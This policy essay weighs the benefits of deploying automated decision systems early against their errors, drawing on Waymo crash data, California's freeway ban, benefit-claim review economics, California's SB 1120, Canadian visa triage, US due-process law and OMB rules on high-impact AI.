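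Over 15 years, the permissive policy of introducing autonomous vehicles sooner saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the scenarios, and over 30 years it did so in all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Waiting led to about the same number of deaths at best and more than half a million additional deaths at worst.

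A simplified example shows why releasing driverless cars early saves more lives than waiting. Suppose 40,000 people a year die on the roads and driverless cars do a quarter of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, so waiting ten years for better ones would mean 10,000 more deaths. Cars that are 90% safer would prevent 9,000 deaths a year. If experience with the early cars brings that improvement two years sooner, early release saves another 16,000 lives.

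Releasing the cars early can also lead to more deaths than waiting. If a terrible crash by one of the early cars leads to a ban that delays the 90%-safer cars, each year of delay means 9,000 more deaths. A delay of just over 13 months would cancel out the 10,000 lives saved by not waiting. Early release also does harm if the cars seemed 10% safer but were actually 10% more dangerous.

That mistake would be hard to detect. American roads have about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive roughly 35 billion miles to have an even chance of showing a 10% reduction in deaths by the usual statistical standard. Waymo's fleet, at four million miles a week, would need more than 160 years. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) reports that earlier research also found that proving safety by road tests before release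 would take decades or longer. A regulator that adopted RAND's permissive policy would therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as simulations and data on less serious crashes.

RAND's figure of half a million lives comes from a model that compares only release dates, though it is sometimes cited as the effect of regulation in general. A law that requires an operator in the cab still lets trucks drive and developers learn. It would lead to deaths in the way the model describes only if it made the trucks so expensive that hauliers didn't buy them, and the trucks were in fact safer.

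### Waymo's 271 million miles

Some of what RAND had to assume can now be measured from real driving. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,020 crashes in which someone was injured. Waymo had about 180, or 82% fewer.

| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
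|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's rate varies much less between cities than the human rate, so the percentages depend heavily on the estimate for human drivers. Waymo raises that estimate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the overall reduction would still be about 74%.

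An independent analysis of crash reports by the insurers' institute supports the result. It estimated that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate of these crashes was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

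Waymo has passed the 75% mark on injury crashes that RAND treated as a strict standard, though RAND was counting deaths. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistical finding on fatal crashes. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected over 271 million miles, and even a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 5% chance of driving that far without one. Waymo's figure for crashes with serious injuries or deaths is better evidence. It had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, but the figure doesn't distinguish deaths from injuries.

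Remote agents supported the cars in these results. Nobody has published crash rates for the same cars without that help, so the results can't show whether Waymo could do without it. But a fleet with no drivers on board and about one remote agent for every 43 vehicles can be much safer than human drivers.

The safety of driverless vehicles from companies other than Waymo is mostly unknown. Companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The insurers' institute counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, and ten for Amazon's Zoox, but couldn't calculate a crash rate for either without mileage data.

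The record is even weaker evidence about trucks. Waymo's results come from passenger cars on city streets, and its comparison leaves out freeways, where long-distance trucks do most of their driving. Trucks also need more room to stop and do more damage in a crash. The drivers that driverless trucks would replace are trained professionals, who may crash less often than the average motorist.

### The freeway ban

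Two incidents soon gave California a reason to distinguish between streets and freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In the other incident, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

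California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". It had already restricted Waymo after earlier incursions into construction zones, but the incursions continued despite Waymo's corrections. Waymo replied that the construction incident had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California.

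*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the ban applies to both the permit for public service and the permit for driverless testing. The cars may still use ordinary streets. The regulator could restrict the one kind of road where it had seen a repeated fault without requiring anyone to approve individual trips. Remote confirmation would have kept the cars out of the construction zone only if their software had identified the closure as a problem and requested confirmation. An alert driver on board might have noticed the closure even if the software had not.

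The 82% figure covers only surface streets, so the ban doesn't contradict it. The ban also doesn't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways, because human drivers enter construction zones too and sometimes kill workers. Waymo hasn't published a freeway crash rate and says it has driven too few freeway miles to compare. Until it publishes one, nobody can calculate whether the ban prevents more injuries than it causes by sending passengers onto slower streets or back to human drivers.

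## Weighing delay against error

A ban on driverless cars on freeways may prevent some injuries and cause others, so its benefits and harms can both be counted in injuries. A review rule usually requires comparing different kinds of harm, such as one claimant being wrongly refused benefits and another waiting a week without money. Putting a dollar value on both harms is crude, but it shows which facts determine the answer and how much each fact would have to change to reverse it.

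### The value of one review

For an average case, human review is worth having if

(error rate × catch rate × loss per error) − (correct rate × spoil rate × loss per spoiled decision) > reviewer's cost + daily cost of delay × days waited

The benefit of review is the value of correcting the machine's errors, minus the harm done when the reviewer changes a correct decision to a wrong one. Against this are the reviewer's pay and what people lose by waiting for her. The break-even wait is the delay at which the benefit equals the sum of these two. It is calculated by subtracting the reviewer's pay from the benefit and dividing the result by what people lose per day of waiting.

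In an invented example, an agency's software grants and denies benefit claims, and 5% of its grants and 5% of its denials are wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the wrong decisions but reverses 1% of the correct ones. A wrongful denial costs $2,000, mostly to the claimant, and a wrongful grant costs taxpayers $500. Each review costs $15, and each day of delay costs $10.

| Per decision reviewed | Denials | Grants |
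|---|---|---|
| Value of errors corrected | 5% × 50% × $2,000 = $50.00 | 5% × 50% × $500 = $12.50 |
| Harm from correct decisions spoiled | 95% × 1% × $500 = $4.75 | 95% × 1% × $2,000 = $19.00 |
| Net value before costs | $45.25 | −$6.50 |
| Net value after paying the reviewer | $30.25 | −$21.50 |
| Break-even wait | About three days | None |

Reviewing grants does harm even if the review is free and instant, because wrongly overturning a grant costs $2,000, while correcting a mistaken one saves only $500. A reviewer of denials corrects the $2,000 errors and risks making only $500 ones.

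If reviewing a denial takes nine days, as it did for the warehouse worker's claim, the costs come to $105, compared with a gain of $45.25. At the same catch and spoil rates, about 11% of denials would have to be wrong to justify that wait.

Changing one assumption can reverse either answer. If better software makes only 1% of denials wrong, reviewing a denial gains $5.05, less than the $15 cost of the reviewer, even with no delay. If organised fraud raises the cost of a wrongful grant from $500 to $2,000, reviewing a grant gains $31 before costs and is worth a wait of about a day and a half. Reviewing grants breaks even when each wrongful grant costs $1,360. An agency facing organised fraud may therefore have good reason to review payments it was previously right to release unchecked.

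The figure of $10 a day is probably too high for denials, because the agency owes nothing to 95% of the people whose denials it reviews. If only the other 5% lose anything by waiting, the average cost is 50 cents a day, and the break-even wait rises from three days to about two months. The true cost is probably between 50 cents and $10, since people who will be correctly refused may still put off looking for other help until they hear. With grants, almost everyone in the queue is waiting for money they should already have.

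### Reviewing only some decisions

Suppose the same agency makes 800 grants and 200 denials a week. If officials review every decision, their changes to denials are worth $9,050, but their changes to grants do $5,200 of harm and their time costs $15,000. The agency and its claimants lose $11,150, not counting the harm from delay. If officials review only the denials, the net gain is $6,050, again not counting delay. They also have a fifth of the work, so they can review each denial sooner unless the agency cuts the team in proportion.

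Software that can tell doubtful denials from clear ones can save more. Suppose 9% of the denials in the doubtful half are wrong and 1% of those in the clear half. Reviewing a doubtful denial is then worth a wait of about seven days, while reviewing a clear one isn't worth the reviewer's wages. Reviewing only the doubtful half raises the weekly gain to about $7,000 and halves the queue again. In hybrid reading for eye screening, specialists likewise look only at photographs that the software has flagged.

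Singh and colleagues tested this kind of sorting on their 15 datasets, which include loan defaults, card fraud and truck breakdowns. They set the cost of a false alarm at 1, a missed case at 10 and a review at 0.5. The average cost per case was 0.31 when ambiguous cases went to a person and 0.51 when software decided every case using the best threshold. But elsewhere the paper gives the cost of the fully automatic method as 0.34, which would shrink the saving from 39% to about 8%. There was a saving only when reviewers were wrong in fewer than 18% of cases.

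### Software that may approve but not refuse

The example suggests letting software approve cases and leaving refusals to people when a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful approval. Wisconsin's tool for releasing held unemployment claims worked this way. California's health insurance law includes a version of this idea, and Canada applies it to visas.

Californian insurers denied about a quarter of claims in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. In a statement from the California State Senate, supporters argued that an algorithm doesn't have a patient's full medical history and can produce wrong or biased decisions. Under the Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an insurer's software may not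 "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer's ordinary staff may approve a doctor's request, but only a licensed clinician may deny it.

The Act is less clear on whether software may approve a request by itself. Under the Act, only a clinician may also make "a determination of medical necessity", and an approval looks like such a determination. Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, read the Act as requiring a clinician for approvals too. If they are right, California requires per-case review, and a patient whose request the software could approve at once may have to wait up to five business days, or 72 hours if her condition is urgent. It seems at least as natural to read the Act as barring software only from denying, delaying or modifying care, because the legislature would probably have listed approving if it had meant to ban that too. A cautious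 insurer may follow the stricter reading anyway.

The Act bans "delay" but doesn't say when referring a request to a clinician counts as delay. If software approves most requests immediately and refers the rest, the remaining patients wait because the software referred them. A court could hardly treat every such referral as unlawful without making selective review impossible.

The Act is stronger on accountability. An insurer that denies care must give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. But the Act doesn't set a minimum time for the review, so a hurried clinician could still confirm a denial after a glance at the file.

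Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), began using software to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018, and added applications from all other countries in January 2022. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) explains that the software picks out simple applications, such as those from certain people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years, and can find the applicants eligible. An officer then checks for security risks and criminal records and makes the final decision. The software can't refuse an application or recommend a refusal. Officers fully assess every application it doesn't find eligible, along with a share of the simple ones to check the system.

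An officer still handles every visitor visa application, but has less to decide on simple ones. Canada has gone further with electronic travel authorisations and a temporary scheme for Ukrainians, where software can give some applicants final approval without an officer, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*.

### Who waits in the slow queue

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, reported that its system made the eligibility assessment 87% faster for simple visa files. That assessment is only one step of the process. The department also said that "some applicants" got decisions sooner, but did not say how many applicants or how many days sooner.

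The effect on other applicants depends on how the department uses the time saved. Suppose 1,000 applications each need ten minutes for the eligibility assessment, and 400 of them are simple. An 87% saving on those 400 frees 58 of the 167 total hours. People in the slow queue benefit if officers spend those hours on the other 600 applications, but not if the department cuts staff instead. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing for the minister, states that the tools let officers focus on complex cases and that staff reductions at the department are unrelated to AI. It gives no waiting times for applicants whom the software doesn't approve.

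Those applicants may not be a random group. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that a tool can learn from past applications how likely an officer is to approve a similar one. If officers used to be unduly suspicious of people from a particular country, software that learned from their decisions may keep sending such people to the slow queue. An earlier visit to Canada can also help an application, so first-time visitors are presumably more likely to wait. The department checks its rules for discriminatory effects before using them, but New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* notes that no independent review has examined whether the visa triage produces uneven results. There is some reason to conduct one, because in 2022 a parliamentary committee concluded that racial bias had contributed to low approval rates for French-speaking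 Africans who applied for study permits, though that inquiry wasn't about this software.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's official impact assessment of the visa system with posts on Canadian immigration forums on Reddit. The assessment puts the system in a class for moderate, reversible impacts and rates its effect on individuals' rights as "little to no impact". Applicants wrote about job offers that would expire and family events they might miss. One woman, whose parents had already been refused visas, wanted them with her when she gave birth in November, and a visa granted in January could not reverse their absence. Only about 5% of the 3,227 posts fell into groups specific to visitor visas, and people with bad experiences are probably more likely to post. The posts show how waiting can harm applicants, but not how often the software is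 responsible.

Lawyers also worry about how officers review applications that the software hasn't approved. According to the impact assessment, officers don't see the triage rules or the software's analysis. But the department trains them not to treat the lack of automatic approval as a reason to refuse, which suggests that they can often tell when an application wasn't approved automatically. Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* suggests that an officer who knows how the software classed an application may be swayed by it. One immigration lawyer told New Canadian Media that internal figures indicate officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application.

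When software approves some applications and leaves the rest to an officer, it can change her expectations even if she knows nothing about its analysis. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants don't qualify, and the software approves 400 who do. Half of the remaining 600 should be refused, compared with three in ten of the original group. An officer who gets used to refusing every second application may look less carefully at the good ones and wrongly refuse more of them.

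An applicant has no formal way to challenge her place in the queue. IRCC told New Canadian Media that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. Neither helps someone who is still waiting for a decision.

The department has also favoured a model it can explain. Das and colleagues report that Canada's National Research Council recommended trying more complex models, but IRCC kept its decision trees, which sort applications by a series of simple tests. This resembles the trade-off between accuracy and explainability that Wallace and Castro predicted review laws would cause, although nobody has shown that the department gave up any accuracy.

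### What American law lets agencies weigh

Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* in 1976, the US Supreme Court has weighed the cost of a safeguard against the errors it prevents. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's Social Security disability benefits after deciding from his medical records that he was no longer disabled. He could have a hearing, but only after the payments ended. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, the Court had required a hearing before an agency cut off welfare. In Eldridge's case, it ruled that the Constitution's guarantee of due process did not require a hearing before disability benefits were stopped.

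The Court treated Eldridge differently because disability benefits didn't depend on being poor, doctors' reports usually settled whether a claimant was disabled, and a claimant who won his hearing would get the missing payments. It allowed payments to stop before a hearing even though a final decision could come more than a year later.

Ho and colleagues set out the three factors that the Court told judges to balance: the private interest at stake, the risk of wrongly depriving someone of it together with the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including administrative cost. These match much of the decision rule. The private interest is the loss per error, the risk and the value of safeguards correspond to the error and catch rates, and the reviewer's pay is an administrative cost. Delay to other claimants is not a separate factor, although a judge could count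 it under the government's interest in running the programme well. The omission is understandable because Eldridge was already receiving benefits and wanted the agency to wait before stopping them. But a review that delays a new applicant's first payment can itself harm the applicant.

Ho and colleagues compare a lawsuit over an automated system with one over a manual process. Michigan let its untested MiDAS system issue fraud accusations, and a state court found that this violated due process. Missouri kept its understaffed manual process for food assistance but still faced a due process claim, and a federal court ordered monitoring of how promptly the agency answered calls and offered interviews.

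In April 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum safeguards for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems, assess and monitor their effects, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected should be able to get a timely human review and appeal where appropriate. The memo doesn't require a person to approve each decision, and a footnote gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act faster than a person could.

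An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system if it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or if it would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground calls for roughly the comparison in the decision rule. The second, which a large backlog might meet, doesn't require the officer to estimate how many errors the safeguard prevents. The officer must put the reasons in writing, recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

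Agencies have barely used their power to waive the safeguards, which had to be in place by 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that most agencies didn't mention waivers in their public lists of AI systems. The Energy Department had one, which waived an independent review of a document-search tool that wasn't high-impact. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review.

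Agencies can also avoid the safeguards by reclassifying a system as not high-impact. The Energy Department reclassified two systems and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified one. These may have been honest corrections, since the Energy Department's two were general office assistants, but the possibility of reclassification makes the low number of waivers less reassuring.

In federal hiring, human review can affect whether an AI system is classified as high-impact. Kupor (2026), writing as director of the Office of Personnel Management, advised in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the applicant's documents and justifies the result from them. If officials merely ratify the AI's output, the agency must treat the system as high-impact. This sensibly gives no credit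 for rubber-stamping, but it also means that an agency can avoid the memo's testing requirements by having someone study every file, which is slow, while an agency that relies on the software must prove that it works. Kupor also urges agencies to use AI to cut the average time to hire to 80 days.

### What official cost estimates leave out

In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that organisations using a high-risk system would spend about €5,000 to €8,000 a year on the time needed to oversee it. The Commission's cost estimates drew on *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which put the cost of compliance at 17% of investment in AI, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*.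 Human oversight is only one of the requirements included in that 17%.

At €40 an hour, the estimated €5,000 to €8,000 pays for 125 to 200 hours. If each review took six minutes, one person could check between 1,250 and 2,000 decisions, fewer than a large benefits agency may make in a day. The estimate might cover someone who supervises a system and intervenes occasionally, which is closer to what Article 14 of the Act requires, but it would be far too low for checking every decision.

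The public argument was mostly about a different expense, the quality management system, which is the set of procedures a company uses to show that its products meet the rules. The Center for Data Innovation, which had published Wallace and Castro's report, calculated that a small business could spend up to €400,000 on one high-risk product, most of it on such a system. CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the Commission's study, replied that a new system would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, and that only firms without one would pay the full amount. The Center's figure is close to the top of that range plus one year's maintenance. Commission staff said they had left the expense out of the impact assessment because most AI companies already had such systems, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

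All of these figures measure what organisations spend. They leave out the time people spend waiting, the services that are never launched and the wrongful decisions that review prevents. In the benefits example, a nine-day wait costs claimants $90 per case, six times the $15 paid to the reviewer.

### Objections to the calculation

Some defenders of human review would reject the whole method because they think rights should not be traded for other benefits. In their view, if the state accuses someone of fraud, it owes her a person's judgement, no matter how many other people's payments that delays. The decision rule permits that trade. At $10 a day, paying 10,000 people one day earlier is worth $100,000, which outweighs four false accusations priced at $20,000 each. Many people would find that repugnant, since a false accusation can ruin someone, while a day's delay is a nuisance to most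 claimants.

A legislature can answer this by requiring human judgement for fraud accusations, whatever the calculation shows, and applying the rule to other decisions. It would still have to decide how much of an official's time each accused person should get, and every extra hour spent on one case leaves an hour less for others. Waiting can also violate rights, as the Missouri applicants argued. A claimant who can't buy food while an official checks a correct award also has a strong complaint.

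Another objection is that the gains and losses fall on different people. An insurer saves money when it wrongly denies treatment, so reviewing denials would look like a waste if it counted only its own losses. That is a good reason for a law to require review where a business would not choose it. Averages also hide differences between claimants. Suppose nine in ten lose $2 for each day they wait, and the tenth, who is about to be evicted, loses $82. The average is still $10 a day, but a three-day wait costs the tenth person $246. An agency can allow for this by calculating the cost separately for each group and giving more weight to poor people's losses. It could then pay the most urgent cases first and check them afterwards. The weights are moral judgements, and the agency should publish them so people can dispute them.

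The rule is also misleading when errors share a cause. Suppose 500 of 10,000 denials are wrong. If the errors are unrelated, a reviewer with a 50% catch rate will correct about 250. If one faulty instruction produced all 500, that rate is a poor guide. The reviewer may apply the same instruction and catch none, as Michigan's investigators apparently did with averaged wages, or she may recognise the fault early and get the agency to stop the software, which prevents nearly all of the errors. Each error may also do more harm when hundreds of people appeal at once and the tribunal can't keep up.

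A reviewer who can stop the software is much more valuable when its errors share a cause. But she can usually find such errors by checking a random sample of decisions, if she has the original evidence and enough time to work out why the errors look alike.

The most practical objection is that agencies often don't know their error rates. Ho and colleagues argue that this makes it impossible to balance the *Mathews* factors meaningfully. Not knowing the rates also lets each side assume whatever rate suits it. But the IRS has shown that a large agency can measure the accuracy of its staff and software. In the late 1970s Congress's audit office tested the IRS's telephone help line and found that about 87% of its answers were correct. The IRS objected to the auditors' methods in later rounds and built its own system of test calls, which the auditors validated in 1989.

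That year the IRS also began trying out software that guided its staff through the questions to ask a caller. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy, but the auditors pointed out that the IRS hadn't checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all. OMB refused to keep funding the experiment without further testing. By 2023 the IRS reported that it answered 90.4% of tax law questions correctly.

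A benefits agency could begin with a small audit. Suppose experienced officials carefully recheck 400 randomly chosen past denials and find 20 wrong. The true error rate is then probably between about 3% and 8%. If the other figures in the benefits example are unchanged, the break-even wait is between one and six days. The agency would know that a same-day review of denials was worthwhile and that a nine-day wait was too long. To decide about a three-day wait, it would have to audit more cases.
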